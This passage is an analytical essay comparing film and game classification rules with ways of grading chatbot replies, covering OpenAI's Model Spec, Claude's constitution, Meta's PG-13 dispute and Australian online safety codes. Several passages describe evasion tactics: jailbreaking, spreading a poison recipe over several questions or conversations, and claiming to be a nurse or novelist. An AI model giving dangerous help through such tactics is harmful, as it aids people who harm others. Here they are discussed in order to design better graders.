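The parliaments of New Zealand and Australia have specified in law which parts of the context classifiers must consider. New Zealand's 1993 classification act, excerpted in a Classification Office fact sheet, requires them to consider the dominant effect of the publication as a whole, the impact of the medium, and any merit, value or importance the work has in fields such as art, education and science. The full list, quoted in *A State's Increasing Role in Monitoring Expression*, also includes the people or age groups likely to receive the work, the purpose for which it "is intended to be used", and any other relevant circumstances.

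The factors do not apply to material that the act lists separately as objectionable by definition. A work on that list is banned regardless of its artistic merit or educational purpose, so a classifier has to check the list before considering context.

Section 11 of Australia's act requires classifiers to consider community standards, a film's literary, artistic or educational merit, its general character (including whether it is medical, legal or scientific) and its intended or likely audience. The Classification Review Board (2004), which reconsiders disputed ratings, considered these factors in its decision on the French film *Anatomy of Hell*.

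Merit fits awkwardly into a severity grade, because a great war film can frighten a ten-year-old as badly as a poor one. Merit makes more sense as a reason to allow something despite its impact. In the Australian guidelines, it matters most clearly at the boundary between R18+ and a ban. They refuse some "exploitative" depictions, and define the word to cover only material "lacking moral, artistic or other values". CARA avoids the problem because its raters do not evaluate a film's quality or social value.

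Australian law also uses a film's purpose to decide whether it needs a rating. The act exempts fifteen types of film, including scientific films, news and films whose main purpose is training or instruction (Australian Government, 2017). But a film loses the exemption if it contains material likely to earn an M rating or higher. A surgical training film that shows an amputation in close-up would therefore probably need a rating, while a gentle video on bandaging a cut would not.

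### Depicting, endorsing and instructing

A film can show a burglary, make burglary look admirable, or teach the viewer how to open a particular lock. One scene can do all three, but rating boards treat them differently.

Under the Motion Picture Association's guide, a film's theme alone, however grim, cannot take its rating above PG-13. Only how the film depicts that theme can raise the rating to R or NC-17. A film in which characters discuss a suicide can therefore stay at PG-13, while one that shows the suicide might not.

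Australia can ban a film for endorsing crime or violence, or for giving instruction in it. The National Classification Code (Australian Government, 2005) refuses classification to films that "promote, incite or instruct in matters of crime or violence", a list that does not include merely depicting crime. The film guidelines narrow the rule somewhat by referring to "detailed" instruction.

The leading court case on what "instruct" means concerned "The Art of Shoplifting", an article in the student newspaper *Rabelais* that the censors had banned. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *The current scope of RC content* summarises the result. To instruct in crime, material must teach people how to commit it and contain some element of encouragement. The court applied an objective test to the encouragement, so the writer's actual intent is irrelevant. Nobody has to show that the material was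 likely to cause a crime, and the crime does not have to be serious.

This definition is a poor measure of the harm that instructions can do. A dry set of steps for making a nerve agent doesn't encourage crime, so on a strict reading it might not "instruct" in crime, although it would help a poisoner as much as an enthusiastic version would. Because the crime need not be serious, a guide to shoplifting can be treated the same as a guide to murder. A grader who wants to measure how much a text helps someone cause harm should ignore whether it encourages them.

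Australia's parliament added a separate rule for terrorism in 2007. Section 9A, as published on the legal database AustLII, requires a ban on material that advocates a terrorist act. Material counts as advocacy if it directly or indirectly encourages such an act or provides instruction on it. Praise counts only if it is direct and there is a substantial risk that it might lead someone to commit a terrorist act. The section exempts depictions and descriptions that could reasonably be considered merely part of public discussion, entertainment or satire.

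A news report tested that exception. News.com.au had published an article that quoted at length from *Rumiyah*, a magazine of the Islamic State group. The Classification Board considered whether the article was merely part of public discussion, but refused it classification because it decided that the detailed references and lengthy quotations indirectly provided instruction on a terrorist act. The journalists had a good purpose, but readers could still follow the instructions they quoted. An article that described the magazine's aims and left out its methods would have served much the same purpose with far less risk.

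### Inferring intent from the work

Several of these rules mention intention or purpose, but a classifier usually has only the film as evidence. Boards therefore judge the work's apparent purpose. The BBFC considers "apparent" intention, the Australian guidelines define "exploitative" as "appearing to purposefully debase or abuse", and the courts in the shoplifting case disregarded the writer's actual intent.

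Raters have to judge a film's intent from what appears on screen. The BBFC did not need to know what the director thought about abuse to rate *The Color Purple* (2023), a musical with domestic abuse and references to sexual violence. It noted that the film presents the abusers as unlikable and clearly criticises their behaviour. It also took into account the historical setting, the uplifting songs and the heroine's growing pride in herself, and gave the film a 12A.

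Boards also look for signs of approval. In the Motion Picture Association's guide, smoking in a PG film is brief and "not glamorized", while a PG-13 film may make it look cool. Raters may be more lenient towards smoking that is historically accurate or has bad consequences. Raters can point out to one another the consequences of an act, the behaviour of sympathetic characters, the music and the camerawork.

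Judging intent from what is on screen is more practical than asking the maker. Any distributor can claim that a brutal film is a warning against brutality, and nobody can check that claim, but anyone can check whether the victims' suffering matters in the story. However, a film-maker who knows what the raters look for can supply it. A film might celebrate a gangster for two hours and have the police shoot him in the last minute. A rater who only asks whether crime has consequences would count the ending in the film's favour, even if viewers leave wanting to be gangsters. CARA and the New Zealand act both require raters to consider the film as a whole, which gives some protection against this.

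Even accurate evidence of a film's attitude does not establish its effect, because viewers can enjoy violence that the film condemns. A rule that lowers the grade when a film disapproves of an act therefore measures the film's attitude, not whether that attitude makes the act less harmful to watch.

### Parents' views of justified gun violence

In *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies*, Romer, Jamieson and colleagues (2018) tested whether a character's reasons for gun violence change what parents will accept. They recruited 610 American parents of children aged 6 to 17 from an online panel and randomly assigned each to watch one of two sets of four 90-second clips from popular films. One group saw gun violence that earlier viewers had rated as justified, such as a scene from *Taken* in which a father hunts his daughter's kidnappers. The other saw gun violence rated as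 less justified, including scenes from *Sicario* and *Training Day*. The researchers removed blood and suffering from the clips to make them resemble typical PG-13 violence.

After each clip, the parents rated how justified the character was and how upset they felt. They also gave the youngest age at which a child could see the film and said how likely they were to let their own child see it.

The parents were more lenient towards justified violence. After the first clip, those who had seen justified violence set the suitable age about 0.85 years lower than those who had seen unjustified violence. They were also 0.44 points more willing to let their own child watch, on a seven-point scale, and about 1.3 points less upset, on a six-point scale. The researchers estimated that a fairly permissive 40-year-old parent who had a 14-year-old child and already knew the film would choose a suitable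 age of 15 for the justified violence and just under 16 for the unjustified.

The difference is therefore real but small. Both ages lie between 13 and 17, the age at which a child can see an R-rated film alone, so the parents' leniency would not move a film from one American rating to another. Parents who went to the cinema more often gave lower ages. For the most frequent cinemagoers, the estimated age for unjustified violence came close to 13, but the estimate fell by only about 0.18 years for each film seen in the past month, so a parent would have to see about fifteen films a month to come that close.

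Romer and colleagues also wanted to know why American parents had come to accept more screen violence. Parents in both groups became more upset as they watched, whereas numbing would have made each clip less upsetting than the one before. Parents in the justified group increasingly saw the shooting as justified, and this predicted greater willingness to let children watch.

The clips don't isolate the effect of justification. All four justified clips came from PG-13 films, while two of the four unjustified ones came from R-rated films. The researchers asked parents about the suitable age for the whole film, not the clip, and on average about a third of the parents had seen each film. Some may have given *Training Day* a higher age because they remembered the rest of it. Having seen a film changed the age by less than a quarter of a year, but the effect of justification could still be somewhat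 smaller than it looks.

The result supports CARA treating justified violence a little more leniently, because CARA's ratings are supposed to reflect what parents think. A scheme that grades harm needs evidence about children, which the experiment doesn't provide. Justified violence might well frighten children less, since it upset the parents less. But it could also be more likely to make them aggressive, if they learn from a likeable hero that shooting is an acceptable response to a threat. Romer and colleagues raise this possibility and cite another experiment, in which children aged 8 to 12 who had briefly watched gun use in a film went on to play with a real gun and pull the trigger. However, that experiment tested the effect of seeing guns used at all, not of seeing justified shooting. In TheWrap's *Gun Violence in PG-13 Films Is More Acceptable* (2018), Romer said it was still unknown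 whether repeatedly watching justified violence teaches children that using guns is fine.

The same doubt applies to leaving out blood, which makes a shooting less upsetting and so helps a film get a PG-13. Romer and colleagues worry that hiding the consequences of harmful behaviour makes teenagers more likely to imitate it. A board that combines harm and offence in one grade may therefore give a film a lower grade for a feature that reduces offence but increases harm. The BBFC partly guards against this by also considering whether a film glamorises easily available weapons or shows violent techniques that viewers could easily copy. Kijkwijzer, which grades only harm, makes limited use of context.

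### One drug scene in four framings

An invented scene shows how far these rules settle a grade. Two adult friends share a cannabis joint on a balcony for about twenty seconds, and nothing else in the film would affect its rating. The scene could appear in four versions:

- In a cautionary version, one friend oversleeps the next morning, misses his daughter's school play and has to face her disappointment.
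- In a comic version, the friends get the giggles, order eleven pizzas and hide from the delivery driver.
- In a glamorised version, music swells, the smoke drifts in slow motion, and two shy people become witty and attractive at no cost.
- In an instructional version, one friend teaches the other how to prepare and use the drug, while the camera follows his hands through each step.

The BBFC allows cannabis use at 12A if the depiction is not detailed, glamorised or frequent. In Australia, drug use at G must be very discreetly implied, and at PG, M and MA15+ the context must justify it. Australia refuses classification to "detailed instruction in the use of proscribed drugs" and to material "promoting or encouraging" their use.

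| Version | BBFC | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Cautionary | 12A possible | PG or M, depending on impact |
| Comic | 12A possible, unless the fun counts as glamour | PG or M, depending on impact and tone |
| Glamorised | At least 15 | M or higher, or refused if it promotes or encourages drug use |
| Instructional | At least 15, with possible intervention even at 18 | Refused if the instruction is detailed |

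Under the rules, the glamorised and instructional versions can't get a 12A, and none of the four can get an Australian G, because the friends visibly smoke. An Australian classifier who finds the instruction detailed must refuse the film, whatever its other merits. The BBFC has more discretion. At 18, it starts from the principle that adults should choose their own entertainment, but it may make an exception for a detailed portrayal of illegal drug use that could harm public health or morals.

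Under the Australian rules, the classifier decides whether the cautionary version gets a PG or an M. The story clearly justifies the smoking, so the rating depends on whether the impact is mild or moderate. The ending that makes the scene a warning might even raise the impact, because the daughter's disappointment makes the scene sadder.

The glamorised version could receive the widest range of ratings. A classifier who sees the scene as an attractive picture of two people smoking might give it an M or MA15+, after taking the slow motion into account. One who thinks it encourages drug use would have to ban the film, even though R18+ permits drug use. A small difference of opinion about the film's attitude could therefore move it by several categories or get it banned, whereas on an ordinary scale a small disagreement would usually change the rating by one level.

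Comedy is hard to rate because a joke can make a drug look ridiculous and enjoyable at the same time. Under the BBFC's wording, a classifier could reasonably decide that two adults hiding from a pizza driver are not glamorous, and allow a 12A. CARA would start all four versions at PG-13 or higher, since any drug use initially requires at least that. The Motion Picture Association describes drug use at PG-13 by saying that if its effects are evident, drugs are "not glamorized or made to look fun". That phrase is broader than the BBFC's, so an American rater could justify an R for the same twenty-second scene because the friends, though not glamorous, are plainly having fun.

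## Applying context rules to a chatbot's output

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the comic version of the balcony scene, and it replies with 300 words about two friends, a joint and eleven pizzas. A grader could consider the tone, setting and detail as a film classifier would. But a film classifier watches the whole film and knows who made it and who is likely to see it. The chatbot wrote its reply for one person. The grader usually can't check that person's age or reasons for asking, and the conversation may continue after the reply.

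### How a reply differs from a film

A grader needs to see the conversation that led to a reply, because some replies can't be understood on their own. "Yes, about twice that" is harmless after a question about flour but could kill someone after a question about sleeping pills.

Grading each reply separately can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Suppose a user asks five questions about making a poison, and each answer gives away one step. On a scale from 0 to 4 for dangerous help, each answer might deserve only a 1, but together they make a complete recipe that deserves a 4. Australian classifiers also consider a film's cumulative effect, but they can do it once, at the end of the film. A chatbot developer would have to do it after every turn, and could keep a running grade for the whole conversation alongside the grade for each reply.

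The running grade for dangerous help should never fall, because the user keeps the earlier steps. The grade for harm to the reader could fall, because a frightening story may end by reassuring the child who asked for it. A user who spread the five questions over five separate conversations would escape detection under either grade.

A chatbot user's purpose is harder to judge than a film-maker's. Boards infer a film's purpose from what appears on screen, so a film-maker would have to write and shoot a different film to change what they infer. A chatbot user can change the apparent purpose of a request by adding "I'm a nurse" or "it's for my novel".

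How far a developer should rely on such claims depends on who suffers if they are false. If an adult pretends to be a horror writer to get a gory page, the person most likely to be harmed is that adult, but someone who pretends to be a toxicologist may harm a stranger. A stated purpose can therefore justify some leniency about upsetting content, but it should count for very little when the answer would help someone cause serious harm. This reasoning doesn't apply to children who lie about their age or to people at risk of harming themselves, because they need protection even if they lied.

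A fictional setting also reduces the harm of written instructions less than the harm of a depiction, because a user can copy a recipe out of a thriller or ask the chatbot to list the steps without the characters. To grade dangerous help, a grader could ignore the characters, dialogue and scenery and grade what remains. Nothing useful would remain of the comic balcony scene, but a thriller with accurate steps for making a nerve agent would still contain those steps. The same test would be a mistake on the scale for harm to the reader, because the characters, tone and ending affect how upsetting the text is.

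### Interactivity and unrated content in games

Games are the closest thing to a conversation that rating boards grade, because the player influences what happens next. Australia's guidelines for computer games call for stricter treatment on the grounds that a game may have a higher impact than a film with similar content, since the player takes part in the action and repeats it. The current Australian review proposes keeping this stricter treatment only where play replicates a real activity.

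That narrower rule would probably make little difference to how a regulator treated companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. A teenager who exchanges sexual messages with a chatbot is doing almost exactly what they would do with a real person, on the same phone, whereas pressing a button in a game is not much like swinging a sword. The review's proposal is for games, so a regulator would have to decide to extend it to chatbots.

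The ESRB rates what the publisher put in the game and adds a notice that it does not rate online interactions, because it cannot predict what other players will say or do. This notice is reasonable for a game in which conversation is an extra, but conversation is a chatbot's whole product, so excluding it would leave nothing to rate.

In 2005 the ESRB changed its rating of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* from Mature (17 and over) to Adults Only because of an interactive sex scene that nobody could reach in ordinary play. The game's makers had disabled the scene but left it in the files, and a modification called "Hot Coffee" let players unlock it. After the rating changed, large shops stopped selling the game, and its publisher produced a version without the scene to get the Mature rating back. The ESRB also began requiring publishers to tell it about locked content of this kind.

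Chatbot users do something similar when they "jailbreak" a model by wording requests to get around its safety training. The San Andreas decision suggests that a grade should cover what people can unlock as well as what they normally see. But the studio had made that scene, and the publisher could delete it. A model has no finished scenes to delete, and a persistent user might get it to write almost anything. If grades had to cover everything anyone could extract, most general-purpose models would get the highest grade, and the grades would be useless for comparing them.

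A developer could instead publish both the severity of replies to ordinary requests and the severity that a skilled tester can reach within a stated limit, such as an hour of attempts. A model that produces a torture scene only after an hour of skilled work is safer for children than one that produces it after a simple request.

### OpenAI's rules for context

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company behind ChatGPT wants its models to behave. The October 2025 edition divides the content it limits into three groups and gives context a different role in each.

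Only sexual content involving minors is "prohibited". The model must never produce it, even when the user supplies the text and asks only to have it changed, although the model may discuss the subject factually and without graphic detail. "Restricted" content includes sensitive personal data and detailed instructions for causing harm. The model may produce it only in response to some requests to transform restricted material the user supplied. "Sensitive" content, such as erotica and gore, is acceptable in suitable contexts, including educational, medical and historical ones.

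OpenAI's rule on restricted content allows the model to give a general overview of methamphetamine and its dangers, but not a recipe with precise quantities, temperatures or durations, even in answer to a historical or informational question. Writing forbidden content backwards, in code or in another language counts as providing it directly. By the same reasoning, having a fictional character recite a recipe shouldn't make it acceptable.

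The exception for transformation makes sense if the user already has the dangerous information. But a translation can give instructions to someone who couldn't read them before, and a summary can turn a long, rambling document into usable steps. A grader should compare the reply with the text the user supplied and grade what the model added. The grader can ignore a corrected spelling mistake but not a corrected temperature, which might make a failed recipe work.

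OpenAI asks its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. It admits that this lets some people get information by rewording their request. The model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but it should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could ask the same question. OpenAI calls this "not ideal" and treats the thief's use of the answer as misuse by the user, for which it can take action against the account. In its example of a good answer, the model lists the methods without detailed instructions, which gives some protection when the user is only pretending to be a shopkeeper.

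In another of OpenAI's examples, the model should disregard what a user says about himself. A man who describes himself as 41, with two young daughters, asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him general arguments and decline to tailor them to his circumstances. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get targeted propaganda by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. Under this rule, an honest user gets a less personal answer because the model can't distinguish him from a campaigner.

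OpenAI has updated the document several times since then. The edition of 29 October 2026 is reorganised around five values, including minimising harm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared this edition with an older one and found the basic red lines unchanged and the overall approach similar. The 2025 examples are therefore probably still a reasonable guide to how OpenAI thinks about context, though the wording of particular rules may have changed.

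Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection of the Model Spec on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adapt to this history without overgeneralising from it, overriding the details of the request or revealing private information.

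Every member of an audience sees the same film, so film boards have no equivalent of a chatbot that stores memories about each user. Those memories may show that a user is trying to stop drinking. A cheerful story about a pub crawl would be a worse reply for that user than for most people, but a grader who saw only the story would give it the same grade for both. Showing graders the stored memories would solve this problem but somewhat reduce users' privacy. A developer could limit this loss by giving the grader only the relevant fact, such as "recovering from alcohol addiction".

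Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples because several reasons support the same answer in each, so nobody learns from them how to decide a difficult case. The BBFC's case studies are more useful for this because they include two films that mix brutality with comedy, one rated 15 and the other 18. A developer's graders would learn more from two similar replies with different grades than from another obvious refusal.

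### Rules for teenagers

In December 2025, OpenAI added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe what the model should refuse to take part in with these users, including substance misuse, dangerous activities, and sexualised or violent "immersive roleplay". OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* also lists subjects that need extra care, such as graphic content, disordered eating and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

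The role-play rule resembles Australia's treatment of games because it depends on the user's part in the scene as well as the content. A 15-year-old might be able to get a short story about a battle but not a long game in which the teenager interrogates a prisoner played by the chatbot, even if both contain the same injuries. A grader who applied only the boards' film rules would miss this difference, so a developer that cares about it needs to record whether the user was reading about the violence or playing the person who committed it.

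Cinema staff can look at a teenager's face or ask for identification. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically moved users into a teenage version of ChatGPT if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Such a system may wrongly deny an adult a violent role-play or offer one to a child. This is another reason to grade the intensity of a reply without reference to the user's age. If the developer later discovers that the user was 14, the decision to show the reply was wrong, but the grade is still correct.

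### Anthropic's preference for judgement

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies less on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) explains the values the company wants Claude to have and the reasons for them. It compares this approach to trusting an experienced professional who doesn't need a checklist. It also warns that a narrow rule can teach a model the wrong lesson. If Claude always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the person, it might learn to care more about covering itself than about the people it talks to.

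Claude's constitution still allows for firm rules in three situations: when mistakes would be so severe that people must be able to predict and check the model's behaviour, when the model's judgement may not be robust enough, and when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage people to manipulate it. It includes some "hard constraints", things Claude should never do whatever argument a user offers. In other cases, Claude should weigh the considerations together and never treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

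This is similar to the choice between CARA's word count and the BBFC's unweighted list of factors. The constitution acknowledges that relying on judgement makes behaviour somewhat less predictable and transparent, and harder to evaluate. Some of that difficulty falls on graders, who can easily agree that a reply contains an exact temperature but may not agree that it shows good judgement. A company can train a model with reasons and still give its graders definite criteria, because graders need to know how severe a reply is, whatever reasoning produced it.

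According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI writes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude. A grader should therefore never assume that a reply is mild because the rules required it to be.

### The balcony scene as a chat request

The documents lead to similar replies for most versions of the drug scene, though for different reasons. OpenAI's 2025 rules on dangerous instructions don't rule out a cautionary, comic or glamorised scene for an adult, because none of these scenes teaches the reader how to do anything dangerous. Under Anthropic's approach, Claude should work out what the user is trying to achieve, which is probably humour when a writer asks for a funny scene.

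The instructional version is harder to judge. OpenAI's rule covers detailed steps for illicit activities, but the model is also supposed to consider local law. Adults in Canada may legally use cannabis, so the same lesson could be acceptable in Toronto but forbidden in Singapore. Anthropic's reasons for firm rules hardly apply, since a mistake would do little harm, so Claude would have to use its judgement and might write a fumbled lesson on the grounds that it makes a better scene than an accurate one.

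If the friends were making methamphetamine, OpenAI would allow the scene but would not allow the recipe in any framing. Claude should probably do the same, because readers can follow the story without exact quantities and the recipe could harm people outside the conversation.

In the invented grades below, the request gets the highest grade that a full answer would deserve on either scale. The reply's grade depends only on what the model wrote.

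| Request | Request grade | Reply | Harm to the reader | Dangerous help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comic scene with a joint | 1 | The friends giggle and order pizza | 1 | 0 |
| A scene that teaches every step of preparing and using cannabis | 1 | A full lesson in dialogue | 1 | 1 |
| A scene with a complete methamphetamine recipe | 3 | A tense scene that leaves out the recipe | 2 | 0 |
| The same | 3 | The same scene with the recipe | 2 | 3 |
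| The same | 3 | A refusal | 0 | 0 |

If the developer gave each exchange a single grade, the last three rows might all get a 3 because they all contain the request for the recipe. The refusal would then look as bad as the recipe. The results would also depend on what users asked. If a television series about drug dealers doubled the share of grade 3 requests, the model would appear to have become more dangerous even if it refused every one of them.

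Separate grades also show when a reply is more severe than the request. If a user asks for a comic scene with a joint and gets a methamphetamine recipe, the model has supplied something dangerous that the user didn't ask for. The developer should investigate that case before one in which a user spent an hour trying to get the recipe.

The user's age affects how the model should respond, even when the request's grade stays the same. If a 15-year-old asks the chatbot to play a friend who offers them a joint, it should probably refuse under OpenAI's principles for teenagers. Helping the teenager write a cautionary scene for a school play would be easier to justify, because they would be writing about drug use rather than acting it out with the chatbot.

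### Meta and the PG-13 label

Meta, which owns Instagram, tried to use a film rating without involving the people who award it. On 14 October 2025 it announced that new settings for teenagers' accounts would be "guided by" PG-13. The settings limited which accounts teenagers could follow, what they could search for and which links they could open. According to TheWrap's *MPA Sends Meta Cease-and-Desist Letter Over Using ‘PG-13’*, they also applied the film standard to replies from Meta's AI chatbot, as well as to posts.

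The Motion Picture Association objected the same day, saying Meta had not contacted it. On 28 October it sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter. Ortutay (2025), in *Meta hit with cease-and-desist letter over use of ‘PG-13 ratings’*, reports that the association wanted Meta to stop associating the accounts and its "AI tools" with the rating system, and called Meta's claims "false and highly misleading".

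The association argued that a PG-13 rating can't be separated from the way raters reach it. A group of independent parents watches an entire film, considers the context and comes to a consensus, whereas Meta appeared to rely heavily on automated tools. In its letter, the association concluded that Meta's restrictions "literally cannot be" guided by the rating. It also feared that parents who saw something unsuitable on Instagram would trust the association's film ratings less.

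Meta replied that it had never claimed the association's raters would assess Instagram. It said that parents already knew what PG-13 meant and that the comparison helped them understand what their teenagers might see. It also argued that its references to the label were "nominative fair use", a defence in American trademark law for using another organisation's mark to refer to that organisation's product.

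The association's claim that the process and the standard are inseparable goes too far. The association publishes its criteria, so anyone can try to apply them. Since CARA tries to predict parents' views, a company could test an automated system against parents' own ratings of a sample of posts and chatbot replies. If the system matched parents closely, the company could fairly say it was guided by the same standard. But the company has to show that match, and the public argument on Meta's side was about parents' familiarity with the label, which doesn't show that the system produces what they expect.

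The association had a stronger point about the difference between a film and a stream of content. CARA's criteria depend on a film's length and boundaries. A PG-13 film can normally contain one use of "fuck", so a developer that applied this rule to a chatbot would have to decide whether it meant one per reply, per conversation or per month. A teenager who reads 40 replies a day could see the word 40 times with a per-reply limit and perhaps once or twice with a per-conversation limit. A developer using either limit could say that it followed the PG-13 rule.

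Meta's own description also changed the meaning of the PG-13 label. Meta said that teenagers might occasionally see some suggestive content or hear strong language, as they might in a PG-13 film, and that it would try to keep this rare. A film rating describes one work that raters have seen in full, whereas Meta was describing how often such material would get through its filters. Parents could judge that only if they knew the rate.

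In December 2025 Meta changed its wording from "guided by PG-13" to "inspired by movie ratings for ages 13+" and added a disclaimer. Meta and the Motion Picture Association announced a settlement on 31 March 2026, which took effect on 15 April. Meta agreed to reduce its references to PG-13 substantially and to carry an agreed disclaimer, according to the association's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026). The disclaimer must say that the association is not rating, endorsing or approving anything on Instagram, that Meta drew inspiration from the public guidelines, and that Meta's moderation systems "are not the same as a movie ratings board".

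Meta did not change its content policies. The settlement limited how the company could describe its standard but left it free to keep drawing ideas from the guidelines. The dispute ended without a judgment, so it is unclear whether the fair-use argument would have succeeded. It would be reasonable for other developers to be cautious and to name and define their own grades, even if they copy much of a board's reasoning.

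### Film categories in Australian online safety law

Australian law already applies film categories to chatbots, but mainly to separate material for adults from everything else. The Online Safety Act 2021 sorts harmful material into classes according to how the Classification Board has rated it or would be likely to rate it. Broadly, class 1 corresponds to Refused Classification, and class 2 to X18+ and R18+. If the Board hasn't rated an item, a company or regulator has to predict how it would.

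Industry groups drafted nine codes on material unsuitable for children, and eSafety, the online safety regulator, registered them. Three took effect on 27 December 2025 and the other six on 9 March 2026, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards*. eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026) describes the material as legally restricted content rated R18+ or X18+. The codes focus on images and videos but also cover AI-generated material and companion chatbots.

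A companion chatbot must either avoid generating sexually explicit content for children or check users' ages, and it must provide information about crisis and mental health services. eSafety can direct a company to comply, and breaching that direction risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. General assistants have lighter duties. AAP's *Crackdown on lawful but awful content to protect kids* reports that services such as ChatGPT and Copilot need safeguards against sexualised conversations and encouragement of self-harm, but not age checks. Chatbots that advertise sexual conversations must also check users' ages.

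These rules consider what a service is for, which is more practical than asking each user's purpose. A company that advertises erotic role-play can't easily deny that its chatbot offers it. The weakness is that a general assistant can write the same kind of scene, so its safeguards have to work without an age check.

The film categories don't fit written conversation very well. Under Australia's film guidelines, MA15+ allows sex that is only implied and R18+ allows realistic simulation. A chatbot's text has no actors to simulate sex, so a grader has to decide how explicit a description must be to count as equivalent to simulation. One grader might draw the line at naming body parts and another at describing the act from beginning to end. A developer that works in Australia would need written examples on both sides of that line, since the film guidelines don't supply them.

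The codes also help little with grading below R18+. A story that would be rated M for violence and one that would be rated G both generally fall outside the restricted classes, even when the reader is a young child. A developer that wants to distinguish between them has to add its own grades below the legal boundary.

Even a clear boundary protects children only if the service knows which users are children. In March 2026 eSafety published a review of four companion services, Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. CADE Project's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online* reports that many had no effective protection against sexually explicit content and that most relied on users to state their age. eSafety had sent the companies its notices in October 2025, before the chatbot rules took effect, so the review provides little evidence of whether those rules work.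 Some of the companies have improved their age checks since then. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* says services must also consider whether such checks comply with privacy law and whether the intrusion is proportionate to the safety benefit.

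## Choosing who grades: panels, questionnaires, companies or machines

Grading a film involves two jobs: noting what it contains and turning those observations into a rating. The parents on CARA's panel do both. Kijkwijzer's coders only note the content, and a computer program works out the rating. When the BBFC rated HBO Max's catalogue, software helped note the content and people decided the ratings. How a board divides this work affects what a grade costs, how much context it can reflect and what kinds of mistakes are likely.

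### Panels that watch the whole film

The chair of the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) told NBC Los Angeles that it needs at least five raters for each film and tries to use an odd number to avoid ties. Under Motion Picture Association rules, each rater watches the film and gives a senior rater a preliminary ballot with the rating they think it should have before the raters discuss it. A simple majority decides the rating, according to CARA. Each rater then fills in a final ballot that names the content behind the rating, and the chair or senior rater uses these ballots to write the descriptor.

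The preliminary ballot is a good idea because raters commit themselves before a confident colleague can persuade them. The first ballots would also show how often parents agree without discussion. But CARA keeps all ballots confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a film got its PG-13 by five votes to none or by three to two. An AI developer that uses panels should keep the first votes, because looking for three-to-two splits is an easy way to find borderline cases, where people can defend either of two adjacent grades.

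Raters must have a child aged 5 to 15 when they join, and they serve for up to seven years. The board's chair wrote in Boxoffice Pro's *Celebrating 50 Years of Movie Ratings* that it usually has 10 to 13 parents. The chair tries to choose people who represent the diversity of American parents, but a dozen people are too few to be statistically representative. On a panel of five, one unusual parent has a fifth of the vote.

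CARA hides the names of ordinary raters to protect them from pressure by film-makers and the public. Anonymity does less to protect them from the industry's influence over the board itself. The chairman of the Motion Picture Association appoints CARA's chair, with the agreement of the head of the cinema owners' association, and the raters serve at that chair's discretion. The studios do not take part in individual ratings.

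The BBFC employs professional compliance officers, who need not be parents. According to the BBFC's *Student FAQs*, two officers watch a cinema film together, while one watches streaming or disc material. As they watch, they tag issues such as swearing or nudity in an online system and consider context and tone. They then write a short report, recommend a rating, draft the content advice and send everything to an approval team. Managers refer particularly difficult cases to the BBFC's "Statutory Classifiers", who make the final decision.

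People who watch a whole film can take in almost any kind of context, including some that nobody thought to put in the rules. For example, the BBFC tries to assign at least one person who understands South Asian culture and cinema to every South Asian film. The BBFC's *Rate a Trailer* explains that officers are a little more cautious about borderline content in trailers because a trailer is less likely to provide a story that justifies it. They are also cautious because cinemagoers don't choose the trailers. A grader who sees a single chatbot reply also lacks context, but the developer can usually supply the rest of the conversation.

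Human graders' moods and recent viewing may also affect their work. The BBFC acknowledges that officers' personal lives, or what they have watched earlier that day, can affect how difficult they find some content, though this doesn't prove that their ratings change. When a company submits several cuts of one film to CARA, the chair can space out the screenings so that raters don't become less sensitive to it. People who label AI outputs may read dozens of violent passages in a morning. A developer could shuffle the work, much as the BBFC allocates films at random, and show graders a few of the morning's outputs again in the afternoon to check whether they grade them more leniently.

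The main drawback of panels is the cost of graders' time. A two-hour film takes CARA at least ten hours of viewing time, and takes the BBFC four hours for cinema or two for streaming. CARA covers its costs with fees that depend on the film's production cost and the company's income from distribution. If a person can grade one chatbot reply a minute for six hours a day, a service that produces a million replies a day would need about 2,800 graders to read them all, or about 14,000 if five people read each one. A developer can therefore afford panels only for a sample, which should include the worked examples that other graders learn from.

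### Questionnaires that calculate the rating

According to Kijkwijzer, coders working for broadcasters and distributors take a training course and pass an exam before they receive a handbook and a login. They then watch a production and answer the questionnaire online, but they never choose the age rating themselves.

The form used by NICAM (2004, English version) turned context into factual questions. Coders had to decide only whether all of a film's violence took place in a slapstick context, not how much the comedy softened it. The form gave *Home Alone* as an example of yes and *Pulp Fiction* as an example of no. For frightening scenes, coders recorded whether the events happened in a child's everyday surroundings, such as a house or school. For racist remarks, they recorded whether the production explicitly rejected discrimination and, if not, whether every such remark came from a "ridiculous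 anti-hero" in a comedy, such as Basil Fawlty.

The examples matter as much as the questions. On the form, gushing blood and severed limbs count as serious injuries, but a small bullet hole with a little blood does not. The distinction is based on how an injury looks on screen rather than how severe it is medically, and two coders can apply it in the same way.

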